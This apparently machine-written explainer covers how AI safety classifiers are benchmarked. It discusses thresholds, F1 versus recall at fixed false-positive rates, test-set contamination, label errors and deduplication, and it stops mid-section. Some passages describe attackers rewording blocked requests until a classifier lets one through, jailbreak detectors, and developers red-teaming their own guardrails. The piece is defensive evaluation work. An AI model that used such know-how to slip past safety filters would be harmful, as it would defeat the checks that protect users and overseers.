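# Testing AI safety classifiers: held-out benchmarks, adaptive testing and changing test sets

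## Safety classifiers, thresholds and held-out test sets

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model or filter that reads a text and labels it harmful or harmless. Developers use one alongside a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, to check users' requests, the model's answers, or both. When the classifier flags a text, the application can refuse the request, cut off the answer or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers test a classifier by running it on labeled texts and counting its mistakes. It is harder to tell whether those counts predict its mistakes in use, because developers tend to reuse their test texts while attackers change theirs.

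Testers need a label policy, a written rule for what is harmful, before they can score a classifier. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of openly licensed classifiers, has different rules for prompts and responses. A prompt is unsafe if it raises a potentially harmful topic or is an attempt to get an unsafe answer from the model, while a response is unsafe if it delivers harmful information or advice. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the prompt is therefore unsafe and the response is safe, so a prompt classifier and a response classifier should label that exchange differently.

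Prompt and response classifiers also run at different times. A prompt classifier runs before the model writes anything, so it cannot catch a dangerous answer to an ordinary question. A response classifier can run on the finished answer or while the model is still writing (streaming). *SentGuard* (2026) describes the trade-off between checking early and checking more text. Checking after every token (a word or piece of a word) allows the earliest action, but it requires one classifier call per token and often means judging incomplete text. A check at the end covers the full response but comes too late to stop any of it. The *SentGuard* system checks at the end of each sentence and displays only sentences that have passed. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that can score every token or, to reduce computation, only one in every few, since harm usually shows up across a phrase or passage.

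In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on their own streaming response classifier, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe two mistakes that streaming introduces. The classifier can stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or it can stop a harmful one after the user has already read the harmful part. They also found that a response classifier can largely ignore the response. They built 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response that turns harmful partway through and one that stays harmless. The first version of their classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmless one in none. They argue that a classifier judging the responses would sometimes have flagged only the harmless one, so theirs was relying on the prompt, which both responses shared.

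### From a score to a decision

Most safety classifiers compute a score for each text, often a probability between 0 and 1, and flag every text that scores at or above a threshold the developer picks. A classifier that checks a response as it streams produces a series of scores, so it needs a rule for combining them. The classifier that Lenin and colleagues released flags a response as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70, and the verdict then stands. A single lower threshold would flag responses for isolated high scores, and a rule that required a long run of high scores would miss very short harmful answers. Some classifiers output a label instead of a score. The generative version of Qwen3Guard answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and choosing how to treat "controversial" is roughly equivalent to the user setting a threshold.

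Once the threshold is in place, every labelled text ends in one of four ways. Take a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful responses | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 hits | 50 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 100 misses | 950 correct passes |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. These two rates make up the operating point, and moving the threshold changes both. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 900 of 950, or 94.7%.

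F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, that is, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. In the example it comes to 92.3%. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook, also give it in terms of the two rates:

F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall + (harmless texts ÷ harmful texts) × false-positive rate)

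With equal numbers of each kind, this is 1.8 ÷ 1.95, the same 92.3%. Because of the ratio in the formula, precision and F1 depend on the base rate (the share of harmful texts in the set), while recall and the false-positive rate do not. F1 also leaves out the 950 correct passes.

Real classifiers often score worse than the one in the example. Over 12,347 responses from six English benchmarks (public test sets that different teams share), Lenin and colleagues report a recall of 80.5%, a false-positive rate of 14.3% and a precision of 84.1%. Scores also depend heavily on the task. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with separate labels for prompts and responses, their prompt classifier has an F1 of 95.9 and their response classifier has an F1 of 71.9. These are different models scored on different labels, so the gap doesn't show how good either one is. But an F1 is hard to interpret without knowing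 whether the classifier was judging prompts or responses.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every harmful text above every harmless text. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it is a poor guide afterwards. Hardt and Recht draw two curves with the same area, but if the false-positive rate must stay below 10%, one reaches a recall of 80% and the other only 50%.

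This happens with real detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) in the model's internal states. Some families of attack ranked well above harmless prompts overall, but the detector still caught few of them at the low false-positive rate a deployer would choose. On one model, the detection rate for one family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were randomly drawn, while the overall AUROC barely changed. A deployer runs the detector at one threshold, so the useful figures are the detection and false-positive rates at that threshold.

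### Why a held-out split works

A classifier can do very well on its training texts simply by memorising them. Developers therefore set some labelled texts aside, train the classifier and choose its threshold on the rest, and use the held-out texts only for testing. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

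A classifier's true recall, r, is the share it would flag of all the harmful responses it will ever meet in use. Nobody can observe r directly. But if each harmful test response is an independent draw from that same population, and the developer chose the classifier and threshold without looking at the test responses, then the classifier flags each one with probability r. On average, the share flagged in the test equals r, and the typical error is √(r(1 − r)/n) for n responses. If the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful responses, the typical error is a little under one percentage point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. Halving the error takes four times as many responses. The same reasoning puts the false-positive rate of 5% between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

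Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the interval relies on the classifier being independent of the test texts. The argument holds even if the classifier is complex and nobody understands how it works, which is much of the method's appeal.

A held-out test score is reliable only if two conditions hold. The first is that the test texts are independent draws from the population the classifier will meet in use. A near-duplicate of a training text violates this condition, because the classifier has in effect already seen it. Label errors are a separate problem, because they cause correct verdicts to be counted as wrong. Hardt and Recht warn that defining the population is often tricky and that populations change over time, and they say learning theory largely sets the problem aside. The problem is awkward for safety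 classifiers. XSTest, for example, is a benchmark of harmless prompts chosen because they sound risky. This makes it useful for finding false alarms, but it is not a random sample of anyone's traffic.

The other condition is that the developer doesn't adjust the classifier after seeing which test texts it got wrong, and that people who send harmful texts don't change them after seeing which ones get through.

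### How the conditions fail

Held-out estimates fail in three ways: the developer tunes to the test set, attackers tune to the classifier, or the population, label policy or underlying model changes. Tuning by the developer makes the estimate unreliable, but fresh texts from the same population can still measure the true recall. Attackers and outside changes alter the recall itself. The old figure can then be wrong about current use, even if it was accurate when measured and fresh texts from the old population would reproduce it.

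*The developer tunes to the test set.* Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds of their streaming rule by searching on the same six benchmarks on which they report results. To check how much this raised their scores, they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and scored the other half. The average F1 was 83.3, compared with 83.6 when they used the full benchmarks for both steps. The small gap is believable, because two thresholds fitted to 12,347 responses leave little room for overfitting. The team also collected their first version's errors, some of them from these benchmarks, sorted them into types and generated new training responses to correct each type. They screened out copies and near-duplicates of the benchmark texts, but the benchmarks still influenced what the classifier trained on. Splitting the benchmarks when choosing thresholds cannot detect this influence, because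 the errors came from both halves. F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 after the correction, but it is unknown how much of that gain would hold on fresh responses.

Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook in which Duda and Hart call this problem "training on the testing data" and remark that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples. It can happen without bad faith. Dwork and colleagues list common ways it happens, including trying many versions and reporting only the best, and using held-out results to decide when to stop training.

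*The attacker adapts to the classifier.* A user whose request is blocked rewords it and tries again until a version passes. If the classifier caught each version with probability 90%, independently of the others, a user who tried ten versions would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The 65% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and an attacker who learns from failures may do much better. But even an accurate measurement of 90% recall on fixed texts doesn't tell a deployer how often a persistent attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Lenin and colleagues attack their own prompt and response classifiers every week, record which of the two should have stopped each successful attack, and use the new evasions to build more training data.

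*The population, the label policy or the model changes.* A new language among users can be enough to change the population. The multilingual version of the classifier from Lenin and colleagues misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, so its recall falls when a service gains Hindi-speaking users, even if the classifier stays the same.

Changing the label policy changes which verdicts count as mistakes. The Qwen Team scored the largest generative Qwen3Guard model on prompts twice, once with "controversial" counted as unsafe (strict mode) and once with it counted as safe (loose mode). On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, F1 was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Neither mode is more accurate in general, because the two benchmarks label borderline prompts under different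 policies.

The underlying model matters most when the classifier works from the model's internals. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study probes, which are simple classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and the threshold, and then updated the language model and tested the same prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but still pushes harmless prompts over the threshold. A classifier that reads only text avoids this particular failure because it gives the same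 text the same score whichever language model is in use, though an updated model may well write responses unlike those in the test set.

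## Comparisons on fixed benchmarks and what their scores assume

Developers usually compare safety classifiers with static tests, in which every classifier reads the same texts and nobody changes the texts in response to its verdicts. The numbers in Lenin and colleagues' report on HaloGuard 2.0, their streaming response classifier, are the developers' own, but the report is worth examining in detail because they disclose most of their scoring choices, including several that count against them.

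### Six benchmarks and one average

The table gives HaloGuard's results on the six English response benchmarks. The last column is the F1 a program would get by flagging every response, calculated as 2p ÷ (1 + p) for a base rate p.

| Benchmark | Responses | Harmful | F1 | False-positive rate | Harmful responses missed | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 96.4 | 0.0% | 7.0% | 66.7 |
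| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 81.7 | 17.7% | 21.1% | 71.1 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 83.0 | 18.3% | 19.4% | 72.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 83.5 | 27.0% | 7.9% | 65.3 |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | 85.4 | 5.4% | 6.4% | 29.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 71.9 | 4.9% | 30.1% | 28.6 |

The headline F1 of 83.6 is a macro average, meaning that Lenin and colleagues computed F1 on each of the six benchmarks and averaged the results with equal weight. SafeRLHF supplies 48% of the 12,347 responses and XSTest-Response less than 4%, but each counts for a sixth of the average. Computing F1 on all the responses pooled together would give 82.3. Equal weights keep the largest dataset from dominating the result, but they also allow a few responses in the smallest one to affect it a lot.

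HaloGuard ranks first in this comparison with an average of 83.63, just ahead of two sizes of Qwen3Guard at 83.57. It missed 5 of the 78 harmful responses in XSTest-Response, and a sixth miss would have lowered its average by 0.11, enough to lose first place. Lenin and colleagues call the margin small and put more weight on their classifier having a fifth of the parameters or fewer.

The choice of benchmarks affects the average score more than any single response does. HaloGuard scores higher than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by about 10 points on HarmBench and 12 on SafeRLHF, and lower on the other four benchmarks. Qwen3Guard would have the higher average if SafeRLHF were left out (86.3 to 84.0), while HaloGuard would have the higher average if WildGuardTest were left out (86.0 to 84.4).

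Another problem with the ranking is that the HaloGuard team did not run the rival classifiers. They copied the scores from the Qwen Team's report and from *Shieldstral* (2026), by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, which describes a classifier from the French company Mistral. Lenin and colleagues list 5,978 SafeRLHF responses where Calvi and colleagues list 2,000, so those scores may not be comparable. The HaloGuard team could check how much such differences matter on a multilingual benchmark, where five classifiers had scores under two protocols. For four of them, the two scores differed by no more than 2 points, but ShieldGemma-9B had an F1 of 31.8 under one protocol and 46.8 under the other. Even a difference of one or two points is many times larger than HaloGuard's lead of 0.06.

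### What the base rate does to F1

The F1 score a classifier would get by flagging everything varies between benchmarks. Before its corrective training, HaloGuard had an F1 of 72.3 on BeaverTails, slightly less than the 72.9 for flagging everything. The same version's 58.9 on WildGuardTest is a much better result, despite being lower, because flagging everything there would score only 28.6.

This table shows the effect for the classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Only the share of harmful texts changes from row to row.

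| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 57.4% (BeaverTails) | 96.0% | 92.9 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.3 |
| 16.7% (WildGuardTest) | 78.3% | 83.7 |
| 7% (roughly ToxicChat) | 57.5% | 70.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.5 |

ToxicChat is a set of real user prompts from a public chatbot demo. The 7% comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The 0.1% row illustrates a service where harmful messages are rare. Out of a million messages, 1,000 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 900 of them and raise 49,950 false alarms. To return to an F1 of 92.3 at that base rate with the same recall, it could flag at most about one harmless message in 20,000.

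F1 can also rise because a classifier raises fewer false alarms, even if it catches no more harm. Corrective training raised HaloGuard's F1 on WildGuardTest from 58.9 to 71.9, although the share of harmful responses it missed rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. The false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%. Because the test set has five harmless responses for every harmful one, this meant about 130 fewer false alarms, which far outweighed the few extra misses. On Aegis 2.0, by contrast, the miss rate fell from 23.9% to 7.9% and the false-positive rate hardly changed. A deployer can't tell from F1 alone which of these improvements they are getting.

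### Choosing thresholds on the test data

Lenin and colleagues use one decision rule for all six benchmarks. They found that fitting a separate threshold to each benchmark raises the macro F1 by about three points. This is expected, because the benchmarks differ in base rate and label policy, and therefore in which threshold gives the best F1. But when a classifier is in use, its operators can't know which benchmark a message resembles. Three points is also a large difference in this field, more than separates HaloGuard from OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard (80.9) in their comparison.

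They still searched for the single rule on the benchmarks themselves. Their split-half check lowered the average F1 only from 83.6 to 83.3, but both halves contain all six benchmarks, so the check measures how closely the rule fits the particular responses and not how closely it fits this collection of benchmarks. A developer would have to choose the rule on five benchmarks and score it on the sixth to measure that.

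Rules that wait for a long run of high scores did well on the test sets, because most harmful responses there are long. Such rules can never flag a harmful response of one or two tokens, but these are so rare in the data that missing them barely lowers aggregate F1. Lenin and colleagues therefore rejected any rule that couldn't flag a very short response, at least for the English classifier. The multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag responses of one or two tokens.

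Calvi and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 for both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma instead of searching for one. This rules out tuning the threshold on the test set, but the default setting may suit one classifier much better than another.

A developer can pass far more information from a test set to a classifier through training data than through two thresholds. HaloGuard's 106,043 corrective training responses were based partly on its errors on these benchmarks. Screening them for copies and near-duplicates was sensible, but it can't detect information from the benchmarks about where the classifier fails.

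Suppose a benchmark has 40 harmless responses that use a violent word innocently ("kill the lights"), and the classifier wrongly flags 30 of them. The developer generates thousands of new responses of this type, none of which resembles the original 40. The classifier learns the type, and the 30 errors disappear. The improvement is real, but the developer chose which weakness to repair by looking at this benchmark. The benchmark score therefore reflects the full improvement, while another weakness that is just as common in use, but happens not to appear in the benchmark, remains. In the terms of Dwork and colleagues, the classifier is no longer independent of the test texts. The multilingual HaloGuard was improved in the same way. Its corrective data came from failures on PolyGuardPrompts, and its F1 on that benchmark then rose from 64.9 to 83.1. A benchmark that had supplied no errors for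 training would give a fairer estimate of either gain.

### High scores from reading the prompt

A good F1 on responses doesn't show that a classifier uses the response text. The first version of HaloGuard had a macro F1 of 72.8 but failed on most matched pairs of safe and harmful answers. The benchmarks had not exposed this failure because harmful answers mostly follow harmful prompts. In typical collections, harmful answers are also harmful from the first word. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in HaloGuard's original training set had any safe text before the harm began, so the classifier could do well in training by judging the prompt and deciding immediately.

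The timing of its flags supports the same conclusion. In the harmful half of the pairs, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm started. On the benchmarks, an intermediate version raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the response.

Matched pairs are a useful addition to a benchmark but can mislead. In an early attempt at correction, the share of pairs that the classifier separated rose from 13.9% to 88%, while its average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16. Different language models had written the safe and the harmful answers, and Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. They then had the same model write both. The pairs also come from the same process as the corrective training data, so any classifier trained on that data probably scores too high on them. The team therefore considers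 the result alongside the benchmark scores.

The two kinds of test can favour different classifiers. The released HaloGuard averages the weights of the original model and a corrected one equally. In an earlier round, the team compared this average with the corrected model alone. The corrected model was much better at catching harm as it began (72.6% against 47.6%) but worse on the benchmarks (an F1 of 76.3 against 81.0). The team released the average, but says a deployer who cares more about stopping harm early might prefer a model weighted towards the corrected one.

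### Wrong labels and disputed policies

So far, every disagreement between classifier and label has counted as the classifier's mistake. Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version of their classifier against their own written policy. They judged 66.6% to be genuine errors, 19.4% to be wrong labels in the benchmark and 18.1% to be policy disagreements, where the benchmark's policy differs from theirs. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. By their count, the classifier was not wrong in about a third of the cases.

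That third is a rough figure. It may be inflated, because the developers had an interest in finding bad labels and used their own policy as the standard. They also checked only the classifier's errors, so they would have missed wrong labels that the classifier's output matched, and the benchmarks could contain more wrong labels than they found. The roughly 600 mislabelled responses from the audit would already be about 5% of the 12,347.

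Wrong labels limit how high a classifier can score by judging responses correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, and 5% of each are mislabelled. A perfect classifier flags all 1,000 harmful responses, but the 50 labelled harmless count as false positives. The 50 harmless responses labelled harmful count as misses because it doesn't flag them. Its recall, precision and F1 are therefore all 95%.

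The ceiling is lower when harmful texts are scarce. With 1,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless responses, about the proportions of WildGuardTest, the same 5% error rate mislabels 250 harmless responses as harmful, so a perfect classifier appears to miss them. Its measured recall is 79.2% and its F1 is 86.4. A classifier could beat that only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes, which is quite possible if the same people or the same language model also labelled its training data. Real errors won't be spread so evenly, but a two-point difference near the top of such a benchmark is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

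One remedy is to relabel existing datasets under a single scheme. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 32,460 items from nine datasets, using 15 categories of harm. The items included prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work. Three language models from different companies labelled each item, and the team accepted the label if all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and which categories it violated. This settled 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. The resulting benchmark, GuardZoo, is described as human-annotated, but agreement between the models settled the labels for 62% of the items. If all three models made the same mistake on an item, the wrong label would remain in the benchmark.

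Consistent labels make it possible to measure how training on a label policy changes a classifier's score. Training on Mo and colleagues' labels raised Qwen3Guard-4B's F1 on GuardZoo from 79.0 to 91.4, and that of Meta's smallest Llama Guard 3 model from 25.2 to 89.9. After training, eight classifiers of very different sizes scored between 89.8 and 91.4. Much of the original spread therefore probably came from how well each classifier's rules happened to match the benchmark's.

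The trained classifiers did much worse on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, two sources that the team had kept out of training. Qwen3Guard-4B's F1 fell from 91.4 to 46.4. Part of that drop again comes from the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. The model's accuracy (the share of all verdicts that match the label) fell only from 89.2% to 83.1%. Together, the two metrics imply that harmful items made up at least 57% of the familiar sources and at most 24% of the new ones. F1 would have fallen even if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, so the 45-point drop overstates how badly the model generalised.

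Sometimes the label describes a different text from the one being classified. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) uses 42,899 responses from four language models as its final test of response classifiers. Each response takes the label that the source benchmark gave to its prompt, so a refusal of a harmful request is labelled "harmful". A classifier that correctly passes the refusal is marked wrong. A classifier that read only the prompt, which was HaloGuard's original fault, could score very well.

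Automated judges can disagree widely about which responses are harmful. To label their training data, Jeon and colleagues had seven such judges vote on about 563,000 responses. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for unanimity), was 0.23. They then dropped every response with between one and four votes for "harmful", which removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. This may well be a reasonable way to get cleaner training labels, but kappa rose largely because they removed responses the judges disagreed about. A test set filtered in the same way would lose its borderline cases, and classifiers would score better on it for that reason alone.

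Relabelling cannot settle disagreements about policy. HaloGuard's policy treats a rude answer as safe if it gives no help with anything harmful, so its developers left out RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of insults, slurs and other toxic language. Calvi and colleagues included it, with 42,239 samples in 28 languages. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different average scores.

### Classifiers that take the policy at run time

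One way around the mismatch is to give the classifier the policy together with the text. Shieldstral works like this. An operator writes a yes-or-no question, for instance whether the text promotes violence, and the classifier compares its own scores for the words "yes" and "no":

score = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words, and a result of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. GPT-OSS-Safeguard takes a longer written policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict, so it is slower.

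When a classifier takes a written policy as input, its benchmark score measures the classifier and the policy together. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9 for both Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on a mixture of prompt and response benchmarks, the highest in their comparison. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 classifiers on prompts alone and ranked GPT-OSS-Safeguard thirteenth, with an F1 of 38.0. It caught only 8.6% of the prompts they had labelled as profanity. Missing the rest could be correct if its policy didn't forbid swearing, since most of the harmful prompts in their set come from a collection labelled by an automated toxicity score.

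Whoever runs the test has to write the policy. Artificial Analysis compared classifiers on prompts in partnership with NVIDIA, one of the vendors in the comparison. It wrote one broad policy for each type of run-time classifier, published the wording and used it unchanged on three datasets. The policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the four kinds of harm for which Google advertises the classifier. This procedure is fair for a general comparison, but a deployer with a carefully written policy could get quite different results.

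Ordinary benchmarks can't establish whether a classifier follows the policy it is given, because a classifier that flags everything objectionable will also do well on them. Calvi and colleagues built a separate test for this. They wrote one question for each of 90 categories and had a language model produce pairs of texts for each question. One text violates the category. The other is harmful too, but in a neighbouring category, so the right answer is "no" and a classifier that detects harm in general gets it wrong. In their example, the question is about physical harm and the second text describes a kidnapping.

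GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest F1 on this test, 94.1, and Shieldstral had 91.3. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety scored 91.8, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The test categories differ from Shieldstral's training categories in name and scope, and different language models generated the two sets. But a language model wrote every test item, and a second model discarded items whose labels it disputed, so difficult cases are probably underrepresented.

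Scores on the development version of this test should also be compared with a floor, the F1 from answering "yes" every time. A model with no safety training answered "no" every time and was right 37.8% of the time, so 62.2% of the correct answers were "yes" and the floor is 76.7. After training on public data alone, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 61.1, which Calvi and colleagues take as evidence that it generalises to policies it has never seen. Its precision of 90.8% gives that some support, but it recognised fewer than half of the violations and its F1 was below the floor. Adding generated training data raised its F1 to 84.4.

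*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores the same ability more strictly. It tests image classifiers on the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are correct. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it would get half of the individual answers right but receive no credit.

### Recall, F1 or a fixed false-positive rate

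Researchers who run these comparisons also disagree about which metric to rank classifiers by. Harsh and colleagues use recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. On their 79,331 prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranks first, with a recall of 84.0%, if its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe. If they count as safe, its recall drops to 46.8% and it ranks tenth. Harsh and colleagues report both results. Counting the controversial verdicts as unsafe also raises the false-positive rate from about 7% to 46%, as calculated from their recall and precision figures.

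Classifiers shouldn't be ranked on recall alone, because a program that flags everything would win. On this benchmark, where 54.7% of the prompts are harmful, that program would also score 70.7 on F1, higher than eight of the 14 classifiers. For many services, it is reasonable to argue that misses are worse than false alarms. That argument supports accepting a higher false-positive rate in exchange for higher recall, which requires reporting both recall and the false-positive rate.

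F1 penalises false alarms, but the size of the penalty depends on the base rate, which is often an arbitrary result of how the benchmark was assembled. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised Qwen3Guard's F1 from 61.3 to 75.6 in this test. If each setting kept its recall and false-positive rate at ToxicChat's base rate of 7%, the same change would lower F1 from 39 to 21.

The ranking of classifiers can depend on the cut-off used to label prompts as harmful, as results from Harsh and colleagues show. Many of their labels come from an automated toxicity score, with prompts above 0.5 labelled harmful. They also tried other cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7, which changed the labels but not the classifiers' verdicts. The harmful share of the whole set fell from 90.6% at the lowest cut-off to 24.5% at the highest. They conclude that the rankings are stable, which is true of the top five classifiers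 when ranked by recall. When ranked by F1, the order of those five reverses completely between 0.3 and 0.7, with Qwen3Guard going from first to last and IBM's Granite Guardian from last to first. They also justify the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results all five classifiers have a higher F1 at 0.4.

Very different classifiers can have the same F1, even with the base rate fixed. On a balanced test set, a classifier with 82% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate has an F1 of about 90. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has the same F1, as does one with 99% recall and a 21% false-positive rate. In a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, these three would raise roughly 2,000, 100,000 and 210,000 false alarms, respectively.

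Some comparisons report more than one number. Artificial Analysis leads with average F1, but also plots recall against specificity (the share of harmless prompts that pass). It says the right balance between them depends on the product. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives F1, recall and the false-positive rate for 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples, generated from rules in over 150 published safety policies. It also breaks the results down by domain, which shows differences that an average would hide. For example, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on the examples based on the EU AI Act.

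BELLS, the benchmark behind *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, combines detection and false-positive rates in a single score for classifiers that read prompts. Half of the score depends on the false-positive rate for plainly harmless prompts, a quarter on detecting direct harmful requests and a quarter on detecting jailbreaks. If the false-positive part is the share of harmless prompts that pass, a classifier that flags everything and one that flags nothing each get only half marks. The score leaves out harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak, because the benchmark's designers consider them ambiguous. The designers also report that several commercial products flag anything in that form, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but these false alarms do not lower the products' scores.

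Ranking classifiers by recall at a fixed false-positive rate would avoid most of these difficulties. The tester sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of harmless texts, then compares the share of harmful texts each one catches. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate, and a classifier can't score well by flagging everything. As *Beyond AUROC* argues, it is also close to the decision a deployer faces. None of the comparisons above ranks classifiers this way.

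Comparing classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate can be impractical because the tester needs a score to set a threshold on, and Kang and colleagues point out that several commercial services return only a verdict. For classifiers built on language models, a score can be derived from the probabilities of the output words, but they found no clear evidence that these scores are calibrated, and they avoid threshold-free measures for the same reason. Calibration is not strictly necessary for fixing a false-positive rate, because the scores only need to rank texts sensibly. A classifier with three possible verdicts, such as the generative Qwen3Guard, is harder to compare this way because it offers only two operating points, and neither may have a false-positive rate near 1%.

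The method also needs many harmless texts. Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 of them, but WildGuardTest has only about 1,400 harmless responses and HarmBench has 200. HaloGuard flagged none of the 200 in HarmBench, but with so few responses the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The texts used to set the threshold also have to be different from the ones used to report the result, or the tester is tuning on the test set. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate seems the most useful basis for a ranking when these conditions hold. Otherwise, the two rates at a stated threshold are more informative than F1 alone.

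### What a benchmark has to state

With the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, a reader can recompute precision and F1 for any other mix of traffic. To estimate the uncertainty, the reader also needs the number of harmful and harmless texts and how many of them are independent. The 29,053 responses in PolyGuardPrompts come from 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The typical error on the multilingual HaloGuard's recall of 92.5% is about 0.4 percentage points if all the responses are independent, and about 1.6 points if the translations of a conversation always succeed or fail together. The actual error is presumably somewhere in between. The test set of Jeon and colleagues has the same structure, with 42,899 responses derived from 1,400 prompts.

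The label policy must be available in writing, along with who applied it, whether they labelled the prompt or the response, and how often they disagreed. For a classifier that takes its policy at run time, the results should include the exact wording. The results should also state how intermediate verdicts were counted. Lenin and colleagues copy Qwen3Guard's scores in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues count it the same way. Calvi and colleagues average the strict and loose results, which gives a figure that no single setting of the classifier produces.

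A benchmark report should also state which data was used to set each classifier's threshold, whether errors on the test set influenced the training data, and whether the tester ran the rival classifiers or copied their results. Keeping the test texts private makes some reuse of the test set harder. The BELLS team withholds most of its prompts, partly to stop developers from gaming the benchmark and partly because the prompts could be misused, but this also prevents outsiders from checking those prompts' labels.

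The source of the harmless texts needs as much attention as the source of the harmful ones. Harsh and colleagues assembled a benchmark from four datasets, but every harmless prompt comes from one of them, RealToxicityPrompts, which they acknowledge could bias the results. Nearly 12,000 of the harmful prompts come from the other three datasets. A classifier could label all of those correctly by recognising the style of the datasets, without judging whether the prompts are harmful.

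## Experiments that change the split and remove duplicates

Testing a classifier on close copies of its training data shows little about how well it handles new texts. To measure how much copies raise a score, researchers can train the same kind of classifier more than once and change only how they divide the texts between training and testing. They can keep all copies of a text on one side of the split, or hold out a whole dataset, kind of attack or period after a certain date for testing. The studies of safety classifiers below all test them on prompts.

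### Finding copies and keeping them together

To find exact copies, a developer normalises each text, for example by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces, and then computes a hash, a short string that in practice is different for each distinct text. Texts with the same hash are copies. The hash has to be computed from only what the classifier reads. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets that represent programs, mostly malicious ones, as images. MalNet-Tiny's creators had used hashes to remove repeated program files, but 14.9% of its test images were still identical to a training image, because different files can contain the same code. A developer who hashed a prompt together with its ID and date would miss copies in the same way.

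Near-copies need a measure of similarity. A common one breaks each text into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and divides the number of n-grams that the two texts share by the number that appear in either. This is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

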